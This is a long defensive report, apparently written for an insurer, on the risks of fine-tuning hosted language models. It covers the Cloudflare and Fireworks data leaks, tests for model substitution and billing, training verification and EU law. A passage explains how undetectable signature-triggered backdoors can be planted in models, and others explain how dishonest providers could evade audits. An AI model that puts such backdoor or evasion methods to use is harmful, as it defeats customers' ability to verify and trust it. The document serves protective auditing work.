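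Fine-tuning probably reduces this risk. An adapter changes the keys and values, so a cache computed with the insurer's adapter is useless for anyone else's model. If the serving software keeps that cache separate from others, only the insurer's own requests can match it.

Customers can test this with two accounts that belong to different organizations. They send a long random text from the first account. Then they send that text and a new random text of the same length from the second account, and note which answer starts first. If the accounts don't share a cache, both answers are equally likely to start first. There would then be less than a 0.2% chance of the repeated text getting the faster answer in 65 or more of 100 comparisons, so that result would be strong evidence of sharing. This test, too, may need the provider's permission.

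### What Cloudflare told its customers

Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak late on September 8 through Cloudflare's program for outside bug reports. The next day Cloudflare took the model offline at 14:00 UTC, corrected the setting, patched SGLang and brought the model back online at 19:40.

The public notice that day was much less impressive, because its title, preserved in IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), mentioned only errors. A customer reading it would have looked for failed requests and had no reason to suspect that its data had reached someone else. Cloudflare published a full account on October 26, almost seven weeks later.

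Part of that delay was arguably justified. Other companies ran the same software, and SGLang didn't release the version that Cloudflare recommends until October 19. Publishing the details in September would have shown attackers how to read strangers' prompts at any provider that hadn't fixed the bug. That is a reason to withhold the method, but Cloudflare could still have told affected customers privately that their data had leaked. Its report doesn't mention whether it contacted them.

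Cloudflare may not have been able to identify everyone whose data appeared in the 155 answers. The answers are easy to find from the length of the prompts, but working out whose data they contained requires either their text or a record of which request last used each page of memory. A provider that stores little may have neither. Cloudflare says it found no evidence that anyone exploited the fault deliberately, but the people whose text leaked have still lost control of that text.

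### Two attacks on Fireworks AI

The leak at Fireworks came from deliberate attacks. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's account of the attacks and describes it as having more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks holds many tuned models. On the website of OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that invests in Fireworks, the company says 95% of its tokens come from specialized models.

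The dates below come from press reports of Fireworks' updates and from Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Notion, which sells an app for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run some of its AI features.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds that someone has used its internal credentials |
| October 9 | Fireworks publishes its first notice |
| October 23 | Attackers hit a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research and development machines |
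| October 24 | They use it to reach those machines and get at more customer data; Fireworks detects them |
| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion about the theft of a small data set, which turns out to be artificial test data |
| November 3 | Notion disconnects from Fireworks |
| November 4 | Notion deletes its data at Fireworks |
| November 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that the attackers may have reached customer data |
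| November 8 | Fireworks confirms which data |
| November 9 | Notion tells its affected customers; Fireworks publishes an update |

In the first attack, the attackers accessed secrets (passwords and keys that let programs use other services) that a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report on the update. In the second attack, the attackers accessed billing addresses, invoices and account balances, though not card numbers, along with the names and descriptions of customers' resources. They also got secrets, model weights and parts of data sets from a small number of customers.

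Both the training data and the models of fine-tuning customers were therefore within reach. How bad this was depends on the state of the weights, which the press reports leave unclear. 杨 calls them "unfinished", while Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, calls them "incomplete". Half of an adapter's files might be of little use to a thief, but a checkpoint from the middle of a training job could be a complete, working model that has already learned from thousands of letters. An affected customer should ask which it was and request the names of the files.

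Fireworks says it found no evidence that prompts or answers were stolen from its live service, which it says keeps no data by default. It replaced the affected credentials, tightened access to its networks and storage, and hired Unit 42 to investigate. It also temporarily switched off the feature that let customers upload data sets for training and for batch jobs, which process many requests together. That was a sensible precaution, but a customer in the middle of a fine-tuning project would have had to find another way to continue.

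The attackers seem to have been after money. Fireworks links them to a group that steals access to AI models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking that leaves the victim paying for the thief's computing. They may have had little interest in claims letters, but this should not reassure claimants much, because criminals looking for keys can still sell whatever else they find.

### How the theft reached Notion's users

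Notion's users had no contract with Fireworks, and many had probably never heard of it. Notion stored their chats with its AI assistant for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI, and sent the chats to Fireworks to be sorted into categories. The stolen data included some of those chats, from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

Fireworks had promised Notion in their contract that it wouldn't keep the data. Notion's investigation found that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used," according to its help page, which Cornelißen quotes. Fireworks had also made public zero-retention commitments, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that they were still in its privacy policy in August. Notion seems to have discovered that the promise was false only because criminals had taken the data.

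Fireworks hasn't publicly explained the contradiction. One possible explanation is that the promise covered live requests, while Notion's sorting work ran through a service that stored data sets. The decision to switch off uploads for batch jobs fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's zero-retention option doesn't cover fine-tuning, so such a gap wouldn't be unusual. The insurer should list each service it plans to use, including evaluation and batch processing, and get a written retention period for each.

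Most of the stolen chats had no label saying who wrote them or which workspace they came from. Notion is right to mention this, but missing labels protect people only if the text itself doesn't identify them, and a claims letter, for example, still names the claimant.

The theft also included data that some customers had volunteered for Notion's training experiments. Probably few of them expected a second company to hold a copy that a third company's machines could reach.

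Notion handled its part fairly well. It cut the connection within a day of the first warning, when it still believed the attackers had taken only test data, and it told affected customers the day after Fireworks confirmed the list. Owners of affected workspaces could see which members' chats had leaked, and some could download the text. But Notion left the owners to tell their staff, according to forum comments that Cornelißen cites. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported on November 17 that Notion had since also found exposed keys to other companies' services.

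Notion says in its notice that this "was not a breach of our systems". OpenAI (2025) used nearly the same words after thieves took data about some of its API users from Mixpanel, a company that analyzed traffic on OpenAI's website. Both statements are true, and they matter when companies argue over who should pay. But the users had trusted Notion and OpenAI, which had chosen the suppliers.

### Keys that customers hand over

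Two other Fireworks customers lost data they kept in their own cloud storage. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. An attacker entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read driver's license data without setting off Uber's alarms. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket containing records of its coding agents' actions. Some records included other passwords and keys, which the attacker used to tamper with a software extension that Cursor distributed.

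Keeping the training letters in the insurer's own storage, as Amazon Bedrock allows, therefore has a drawback, because the provider holds a key and anyone who steals it looks exactly like the provider. The insurer should create a key that opens one folder of cleaned letters, works only from the provider's network addresses and expires when the job ends. It should also set an alarm for any use of the key outside the job. The insurer can do all this without waiting for the provider.

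### What to ask for after these leaks

A customer can reasonably ask for the results of isolation tests that examine the content of answers. The provider should say which limits it tested, when it last ran the tests and whether it repeats them after each change to the model or its settings. A SOC 2 report may not help much. Cloudflare did test before launch, and an auditor can check that a provider tests every release without asking what the tests examine.

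Customers with sensitive data could also pay for dedicated capacity, which is machines that serve no other customer while they rent them. That would have prevented a leak like Cloudflare's. If the insurer's tuned model needs four chips at $3 an hour each, running them all year costs about $105,000, or $2.63 for each of 40,000 letters. Running them for eight hours on 250 working days costs $24,000, or 60 cents a letter. That seems reasonable for letters with medical details but far too much for a florist's product descriptions. The provider must still erase the machines before passing them on, as the flaw in Cloudflare's Containers shows. Dedicated chips also wouldn't have stopped the thefts at Fireworks, where the attackers went after stored data and credentials.

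Fireworks' customers needed to know who else could reach their data. An up-to-date list of subprocessors should give each company's name, what data it receives and for which feature, and the provider should announce additions before they take effect. Such a list could have shown a Notion administrator that switching on Insights meant sending chats to Fireworks. But it might have left out the cloud company that the attackers used, because that company hosted development machines, which aren't supposed to hold customers' data. The insurer should also ask which systems, including those for development, have any route to its letters or its adapter. It can check whether the system description in the provider's audit report includes those systems.

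A fixed deadline for reporting breaches would have helped Notion. Fireworks detected the second attack on October 24 and first warned Notion nine days later. The 48-hour clause that OpenAI imposes on its own suppliers would have required a warning by October 26. Fireworks may not have known by then whose data was gone, and even its first message to Notion, sent a week after that date, turned out to be too optimistic. An early warning is still useful if the provider states clearly what it doesn't know yet, because the customer can start replacing keys the same day.

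Deadlines also add up along a chain of companies. If the cloud company, Fireworks and Notion each had 48 hours to report a breach to the next in line, a user could wait six days to hear of it without anyone breaking a contract. The insurer could ask its provider to hold subprocessors to 24 hours, or to start its own 48 hours when a subprocessor finds the breach. Many subprocessors are larger than the providers that use them and may refuse.

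After an incident, the customer should get a written report with the cause, the dates, and a list of its own affected records. Cloudflare explained the cause far better than most companies would, so other users of SGLang can protect themselves. Notion was better at showing customers what they had lost. Fireworks publicly described the damage as a "limited number of customer accounts", which does not specify how many.

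A provider can produce such a list and still largely keep a promise to store no data if it logs which customer's request used which machine and memory, and when, but not the text. It should also save evidence before anyone deletes it. Notion deleted its data at Fireworks on November 4, two days before learning that customers' chats might be involved, and then had to rely on the copy that Fireworks gave it on November 8. An insurer in that position should ask its provider to lock the files and preserve a copy for the investigators, then have everything deleted once it knows which claimants to warn.

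## Checking that the promised training and the promised model were delivered

It took a theft for Notion to learn that Fireworks had kept its data. If a provider trained on only half of the insurer's letters, or answered with a cheaper model, outsiders would find it even harder to notice, because the insurer would still get a working model and a plausible bill. The insurer can run some inexpensive tests, but they work best on models with public weights and reveal little about how a provider trained an adapter. Stronger methods need the provider's help.

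### Defining service integrity

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity with two conditions, which must hold for every prompt $x$ in the set $\mathcal{X}$ that the customer sends:

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S, x) = \pi(\tau_S(x))$$

$M^*$ is the model in the contract, and $S$ is whatever actually answers. Because a model picks its words partly at random, $M^*(x)$ and $S(x)$ are probability distributions over the answers each could give, including any hidden reasoning. $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap the parties accept, since different chips and batch sizes cause small, harmless differences. In the second condition, $\tau_S(x)$ is the number of tokens the service actually used, $\pi$ is the published price formula and $c(S, x)$ is the amount billed.

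Suppose the insurer pays $3 per million output tokens. A 500-token letter should cost 0.15 cents, and a bill for 600 tokens would break the second condition. Quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, could break the first. Going from 16 bits to 8 shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to 70, so the provider needs fewer chips. The answers may hardly change or may get noticeably worse. Whether the provider has broken its promise depends on $D$ and $\epsilon$, and a contract that gives only the model's name sets neither. The insurer could add a sentence requiring the provider to state the precision it uses and announce any change.

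The first condition is harder to apply to a tuned model. For Llama 3.3 70B, $M^*$ is a file that anyone can download. For the insurer's tuned model, $M^*$ is the model that honest training on the 40,000 letters would have produced. The insurer has no independent copy of that model to compare with, so it would have to verify the training before it could verify the answers.

### Comparing a hosted model with the published weights

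Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 hosted versions (endpoints) of four Llama models at nine providers in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those produced with the weights Meta had published.

Their method is a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a reference copy of the model, collecting about ten answers to each prompt from both. For each prompt, the test compares answers in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same character. It averages these counts for pairs from the reference, pairs from the provider and mixed pairs, and then computes

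$$\text{reference average} + \text{provider average} - 2 \times \text{mixed average}$$

If both sets came from the same model, mixed pairs match as often as the others and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 20, 22 and 15, the result is 12. To check whether chance could explain a 12, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the result is at least 12.

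In simulations, the test caught changes such as quantization with a median success rate of 77.4%. The most expensive audit of an endpoint on one set of prompts cost $0.93.

A failed test shows that answers differ from the reference's, but not why. Perplexity failed every test, but its answers also varied less than the reference's, so unusual settings for choosing words might be the cause. The deviation was still large. On one measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

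The test needs reference answers for comparison. For a public model, the customer can produce them by running the weights itself, although the largest models require a lot of hardware. *Ventor-QTest (2026)* notes that the smallest recommended setup for one version of Kimi K2 has 16 chips. For a closed model, the customer can only compare the provider's answers with earlier ones from the same provider. This could reveal a change, but not whether the first model was the one promised.

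The insurer could also use this test to check whether its provider is serving the tuned model at all, by sending the same prompts to the tuned model and the base model and looking for a difference. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the test usually detected fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the prompts had nothing to do with the training data. If the insurer found no difference, it should ask whether the provider had loaded the adapter. A difference would show that the model had been changed, but not that the provider had made all three passes.

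If the insurer can download its adapter, it can run a stronger check by using the adapter with the public base model on rented machines and comparing the answers with the provider's. The right to download an adapter is therefore useful even to a customer that doesn't plan to leave the provider.

### How a dishonest provider could pass

A cheating provider would probably replace only some answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that it could send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, or recognize well-known test prompts and answer those with the promised model. They also trained programs to distinguish the output of four models from that of their quantized versions, but the programs did no better than guessing. Asking the model its name is also unreliable, because a provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different name.

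*API-TAIL (2026)*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test for partial substitution. An honest provider's unusual settings tend to shift all its answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The test runs each answer through the published weights and scores how unlikely the contracted model would be to produce it. It then adjusts the scores for one overall shift and counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations too high. If that count is higher than an honest provider's settings would explain, the test flags the provider.

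The researchers created mixtures in which a substitute model had written 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Versions of two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', never detected it in the settings where they were compared. The new test wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. However, under ordinary user settings, it never detected one deployment of the model's previous release when that release wrote 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. A provider could plausibly cheat this way, since it may still have the old release running. The test also requires the weights, and the researchers tried it on mixtures they had made, not on a provider caught cheating.

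A tester can run a stricter check, but only if the provider shares the random seed it used to pick words. *DiFR (2025)* contrasts this kind of check with tests of overall patterns. Given the same seed, a reference copy of the model should choose nearly the same words, so the tester can examine one answer at a time.

Some researchers now monitor providers continuously. *Token Arena (2026)* compares endpoints with the developer's own service on a fixed set of 1,024 prompts and flags undisclosed differences. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity (2026)* compares each provider with all the others that serve the same model. This method doesn't need the model's weights, but it would miss a shortcut that all the providers take. These services can help the insurer choose a provider, but they can't check the insurer's tuned model because only one provider serves it.

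### What audits of resellers found in 2026

The clearest recent evidence of substitution concerns gateways, companies that resell access to many developers' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined ten of them in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They trained classifiers on answers from the developers' own services, so they didn't need the models' weights. For requests to GPT-5, the classifier attributed 97% of the official service's answers to GPT-5, but only 13% of one gateway's. Other gateways matched the official service almost exactly.

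Eight of the ten gateways billed correctly for GPT-4o by their own published prices and token counts. One overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%. But this check relies on the gateway's own token count. One gateway that billed correctly reported 365,097 output tokens for the test, while the official service reported 201,060. Longer answers, a different model or an inflated count could explain the difference.

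A customer can count the tokens in the answer it receives but not those in the hidden reasoning, which is often more than ten times as long, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite. They describe one proposed remedy, CoIn, which lets a customer check the provider's count of hidden tokens against a tree of hashes. CoIn requires the provider's cooperation and can't confirm that the contracted model wrote the hidden text.

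Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer restricted models in countries where the developers don't sell them. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through Google and about 37% of the time through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such a test supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it.

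The sample excludes authorized resellers and large clouds, so it is not evidence against them. But it gives the insurer a reason to buy from the model's developer or a company that openly documents where its models come from.

### AFTUNE, a system for checking training

None of these tests can establish what happened during training. A provider could bill for three passes and make only one, start from a weaker base model, or add examples of its own. Jin and colleagues designed a system called AFTUNE to catch this, even when the customer never sees the weights. It works as follows:

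1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before it signs a contract, and the customer computes hashes of its own training examples.
2. The provider divides the job into a grid of blocks. Each block covers a few neighboring layers of the model over a few training steps.
3. Training runs on ordinary chips. The provider saves the numbers that cross the edges of each block, which are the signals passing between layers and the weights before and after. It sends the customer a hash of each, so it can't change them later without detection.
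4. When training has finished, the customer picks some blocks at random. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter, repeats the calculations for those blocks and compares the results with the saved numbers.

The customer learns only whether each block passed, so the weights stay secret. The provider computes most of the hashes itself, but cheating is still detectable because each block starts where the previous one ended, and the chain leads back to the published base model and the customer's own data. If the provider cheated anywhere, at least one block doesn't follow from its inputs, and repeating that block exposes the mismatch.

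Jin and colleagues tested this on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, and two image models. Full fine-tuning of the language models took 11% to 36% longer with a simple optimizer. With AdamW, a more common choice, Llama took 33% longer, compared with 21% with the simple optimizer at the same block size. Adapter training took 13% to 17% longer. Running the entire job inside a TEE took 31 times as long for the smallest image model, and the language models didn't fit.

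The system also produces a lot of data. Training an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples produced about 115 gigabytes of records. The insurer's job has 120,000 examples, counting all three passes. If its letters were about as long as the examples in the Llama run, the records would take up nearly 7 terabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and perhaps 30 terabytes for the insurer's larger model.

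Those records would be another copy of the letters, because anyone with the model could turn the numbers entering its first layer back into the words of the training text. The insurer would need to run its checks soon after training, then have the records deleted, and include them in the contract's definition of "our data".

AFTUNE can also check answers. Recording them made the language models 4% to 15% slower. But the model must run at 32-bit precision, because rounding errors at 16 bits are large enough to hide tampering. The insurer's model would then need 280 gigabytes of memory instead of 140, and the extra memory could cost more than the recording.

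### How many blocks to check

If a share $p$ of the blocks is false, the chance that $n$ random checks catch at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 5% of the blocks are false, a customer who makes 60 checks would catch the provider about 95% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$). With one false block in 10,000, that falls to 0.6%.

The insurer's model has 80 layers. If each training step uses 16 letters, three passes take 7,500 steps. With blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, the job has 20 × 938 = 18,760 blocks. If the provider skips the third pass and invents the records for it, a third of the blocks are false, and ten checks would catch this 98% of the time. Checking a block of that size took 78 seconds for Qwen3 14B, so the insurer could expect ten checks to take well under an hour, unless its larger model is much slower to check.

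A backdoor can be far smaller. Jin and colleagues tested two known methods that plant a backdoor by editing a few layers directly, and each produced only two false blocks. Repeating either block showed an obvious mismatch. But 2 blocks out of 18,760 is about one in 10,000, so the insurer would almost certainly pick neither. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to check about 14,600 blocks. At 78 seconds each, that would take one machine 13 days, although many machines could share the work.

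The calculated detection rates for Llama 3.1 8B follow the same pattern:

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces a tenth of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces a tenth of the examples | 10%, all where the data enters | 97.8% |
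| Alters a tenth of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The third and fourth rows show that a customer with a particular worry can check much more effectively by choosing where to look. The customer must keep that choice secret until the provider has sent all its hashes. Jin and colleagues recommend checking only after training is over, because a provider that sees early checks might guess where the customer will look later.

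AFTUNE therefore works well against a provider that wants to save money, because skipping enough work to be profitable leaves many false blocks. It works less well against a malicious employee who needs to change only one or two blocks. Even a small chance of exposure might still deter such a person, particularly if many customers run checks.

The guarantee holds only if the TEE is secure, the hash identifies a trustworthy base model, and each table of weights fits in the TEE's memory. The provider also has to install the system, keep the records and let customers run the checks. Jin and colleagues tested the system on models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest of which was a fifth the size of the insurer's.

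### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A provider could also run the model itself inside protected hardware. The chip signs an attestation identifying the software it has loaded, and that software can report the hash of the weights. The customer compares both with the values it expects. This works only if someone has published the software or an expert has examined it.

The protection now adds little delay when a model answers prompts. Zhou and colleagues cite tests of NVIDIA's Hopper chips in which it slowed most requests by less than 7%, with almost no effect on larger models. Apple already uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from its devices, and publishes the software images. Google Cloud and AWS rent out protected machines, so a customer with the right staff could run a public model on one itself.

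Customers who rely on attestation must trust the chip's maker and design. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected hardware by measuring its timing or exploiting the way it runs instructions ahead of time. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware used cheap equipment to obtain keys that sign attestations. This is a serious weakness here because the provider or its data center has the machines. The attack would take deliberate effort, though, so attestation still offers good protection against carelessness and quiet cost-cutting.

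A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a chip. The provider commits to a set of weights and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. Producing these proofs takes a lot of computing. In 2022, one system took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. zkLLM, the later method that can need 15 minutes for each token of a letter, handles a language model almost 200 times larger. Jin and colleagues cite a system called VeriLoRA that proves training, but only for adapters because of the computing required.

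| Method | What it can show | What the customer must trust | Cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison test | Answers resemble those of a reference | The reference copy | Often under $1 | Audits of real services |
| AFTUNE | The checked blocks of training are correct | The chip | 11% to 36% more training time for language models, plus storage | Research prototype |
| Attestation | Which software and weights ran | The chip and whoever can touch it | Under 7% for most requests | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
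| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave this answer | Mathematics | Up to 15 minutes per token | Research prototypes |

For the insurer, attestation is the most realistic of the three checks that need the provider's help, at least for identifying the model that writes its letters. It would be less useful for checking training, which may run across many machines and several kinds of chip, not all of which support attestation.

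### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that it can be impossible for a customer without any of this to find a backdoor by testing the finished model, however thorough the tests.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The dishonest trainer adds a hidden check to the model. If an input contains a valid signature made with the trainer's secret key, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Without the key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature. If signatures are as hard to forge as cryptographers believe, nobody who can only send inputs will find one in any realistic amount of time. A rare trigger phrase would be much easier to detect, because a tester might find it by chance.

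Someone who could read the weights might spot that check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from them, but the proof covers only simple kinds of models and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. It doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. The first result is more relevant to the insurer, which can't see the weights anyway.

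The theorem concerns tests of a finished model, so it doesn't rule out detecting cheating in the training process itself, as AFTUNE tries to do. But the second construction shows that a check on training must cover the random numbers, because the trainer follows the normal procedure and cheats only when choosing the random starting values. Adapters also start from random values, in the matrix $A$. The insurer should therefore choose the random seed itself and have the provider commit to using it. Otherwise the model could, in principle, contain a backdoor even if every block passed.

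### What verified training would and would not add

If every block passed and the insurer had chosen the seed, it would know that the provider started from the published base model, trained on the 40,000 letters and nothing else, and made all three passes. If the provider also attested the model it serves, the insurer would know that the trained model was the one answering its prompts, and it would have evidence that very few customers have today.

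The insurer still wouldn't know whether the model was any good. If the letters were poisoned, a provider that trained on them exactly as promised would produce a poisoned model and a valid training record. The checks also wouldn't reveal whether training had weakened the model's safeguards, which can happen even when everyone follows the contract. They wouldn't detect changes the provider made to the base model for all its customers before publishing the hash. And they don't show who read the letters, whether a copy remains on a disk, or whether another customer can access the adapter.

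Leaks and weakened safeguards are probably more likely than a provider sabotaging an adapter for one insurer. If the insurer can push for only one thing, it should choose evidence about deletion and tenant isolation over verified training. A bank or a defense ministry, which someone might want to sabotage, could reasonably choose verified training instead.

### Who has to offer these checks

Hardly anyone currently checks whether a provider delivered the promised training and model. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of hosted models, and only seven dealt with service integrity. Of the ten cryptographic or hardware protections that require the provider's cooperation, eight are methods for hiding the customer's text from the provider, and the other two are protected chips and zkLLM. The studies tested none of the ten on a commercial service. The review isn't exhaustive and undercounts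 the newest work, so its exact numbers matter less than how little of the research addresses integrity.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and laws, including ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's guidance on AI risk and the EU's AI Act. Several cover malicious files in the supply chain, but none gives customers a right to check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill is correct. A provider could therefore comply with all seven without giving the insurer a way to check either.

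In the meantime, the insurer can ask for the provider's records of the job, which any provider could supply. These should show the number of steps, the tokens processed and how the model's error fell during training. The insurer can work out the first two in advance. For example, 120,000 examples in groups of 16 take 7,500 steps. A provider could fake these records, but it would have to lie in writing about a specific job, and an auditor could compare them with the machines' logs. That check would fit in an audit report that covers processing integrity.

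The insurer can also use the invented claimants from the leakage test to check that the training took place. If the model can give any of their made-up phone numbers, the provider must have trained it on the letters containing them. Jin and colleagues describe a similar method, vTune, which adds a harmless backdoor to the training file and tests the model for it afterwards, though this catches only providers that skip the training altogether. The insurer should save a few hundred answers on the day it accepts the model and repeat the same prompts every month. If the answers drift and the provider hasn't announced a change, the insurer should ask which model it is now using.

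## European law: what a customer is owed, and when fine-tuning makes it a provider

A contract obliges a provider to open its job records or run a model on attested hardware only if the customer has negotiated for it. The law requires providers to supply some other evidence. If the insurer does business in the European Union, three laws matter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people named in the letters, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs the technology that financial firms buy, and the AI Act governs AI models and the systems built on them.

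The GDPR and DORA entitle the insurer to more security evidence than the AI Act does, although neither mentions fine-tuning. Under the AI Act, most security evidence goes to regulators, and the rules for high-risk uses start only in December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, set that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

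| Rule | Who receives the evidence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 28, 32 and 33: processor contracts, security, breach notice | The customer and the data protection authority | May 25, 2018 |
| DORA, Article 30: contract terms and audits | The financial firm and its supervisor | January 17, 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 53: documents about general-purpose models | Companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market) |
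| AI Act, Article 55: security of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | Same dates as Article 53 |
| AI Act, Article 15: security of high-risk systems | Deployers, in summary | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 25: help from suppliers | Whoever becomes the provider of a high-risk system | Same dates as Article 15 |

The AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organization that uses a system is a "deployer," and the insurer can be both.

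### The processor contract

Under the GDPR the insurer is the controller of its claims letters, because it decides why and how to use them. A company that trains a model on them for the insurer is a processor. Article 28 lets the insurer use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and it requires a contract under which the processor must:

- use the letters only as the insurer's documented instructions allow;
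- get permission before bringing in subprocessors, and hold them to the same terms;
- help the insurer answer claimants who ask to see or erase their data;
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the insurer chooses, and delete existing copies unless a law requires it to keep them;
- give the insurer all the information needed to show that it complies with Article 28, and allow audits and inspections.

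The last item is the broadest right to evidence that an ordinary customer has, whatever its size or industry. But Article 28 doesn't specify how often the customer may audit, who pays, or whether a SOC 2 report is enough. Contracts settle these points, usually in the provider's favor. OpenAI, for example, limits customers to one audit a year, at their own expense. The insurer will probably get further with a narrow question than with a request to visit a data center. For example, it could ask whether the provider deleted the checkpoints from a particular fine-tuning job, which is plainly information about compliance.

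If a provider trained its own models on the letters without instructions to do so, it would become a controller for that training and need its own legal grounds. It would struggle to find any because the letters contain medical details.

Article 32 requires both sides to take security measures that fit the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption, pseudonymization and regular testing but sets no detailed standard. Replacing names with placeholders before the upload, as the insurer does, is a form of pseudonymization, so it is partly a matter of legal compliance. A provider that never checks whether one customer's text turns up in another's answers would struggle to show that it tests its security properly.

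### Breach notice

Article 33 requires a processor to tell its customer of a personal data breach "without undue delay", but sets no limit in hours. The customer then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 also requires the customer to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, as it could well be with diagnoses.

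The customer's 72 hours to notify the authority normally start when the provider informs the customer. If a provider takes nine days to give its first warning, as Fireworks did with Notion, and the insurer then uses its full three days, the authority hears about the breach after 12 days even though the insurer has met its deadline. A contract requiring the provider to give warning within a fixed number of hours would limit this delay.

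Financial firms have less time. Under DORA's detailed rules, an insurer must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The insurer can hardly meet those deadlines if its provider won't answer questions, so the contract should name someone at the provider who will.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting a personal data breach to the authority from 72 hours to 96, and requiring that report only when the risk is high. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, and customers should check its status before they write their incident plans.

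### When the tuned model contains personal data

The duties to delete data and report breaches apply to personal data, so they cover the adapter only if it contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed whether AI models in general contain personal data in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

According to the Board, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model itself, or obtain such data by prompting it, even by accident. An assessment of anonymity must consider every method that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get that data. Resistance to membership inference and extraction counts as evidence of anonymity, and the controller needs documents to support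 its conclusion.

The Board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but doesn't give a number. An adapter trained on unedited letters would probably fail, given that Noor and colleagues extracted many repeated details from small models. An adapter trained on letters with placeholders for every name, number and address is much more likely to pass, although an unusual injury can also identify someone.

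The insurer's test with 100 invented claimants is too small to be conclusive. Even if it finds no leaks, the leak rate could still be almost 3%, or up to 1,200 numbers if each of the 40,000 letters contained one. A larger test would lower that limit but would still cover only one kind of attack.

If the adapter contains personal data, the provider must delete the adapter along with the letters, and a thief who copies the adapter alone has caused a personal data breach. The provider could not argue that an adapter is just a set of numbers. The insurer should write its contract as if the adapter is personal data, because doing so would do little harm if it turned out not to be.

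The opinion guides authorities but doesn't bind courts. It also doesn't address the GDPR's stricter rules for health data, which apply to many of the insurer's letters. Under the opinion, a company that uses someone else's base model should check suitably whether the developer trained it lawfully, for instance by looking for rulings against the developer.

### Audit rights for financial firms

DORA covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, except some of the smallest. Article 30 lists what their contracts for technology services must contain. The contract must name the countries where the provider will process and store data, and require the provider to announce any change in advance. It must ensure that the firm can recover its data in an accessible format if the provider fails or the contract ends. It must also require the provider to help with incidents, either free or at a price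 agreed beforehand.

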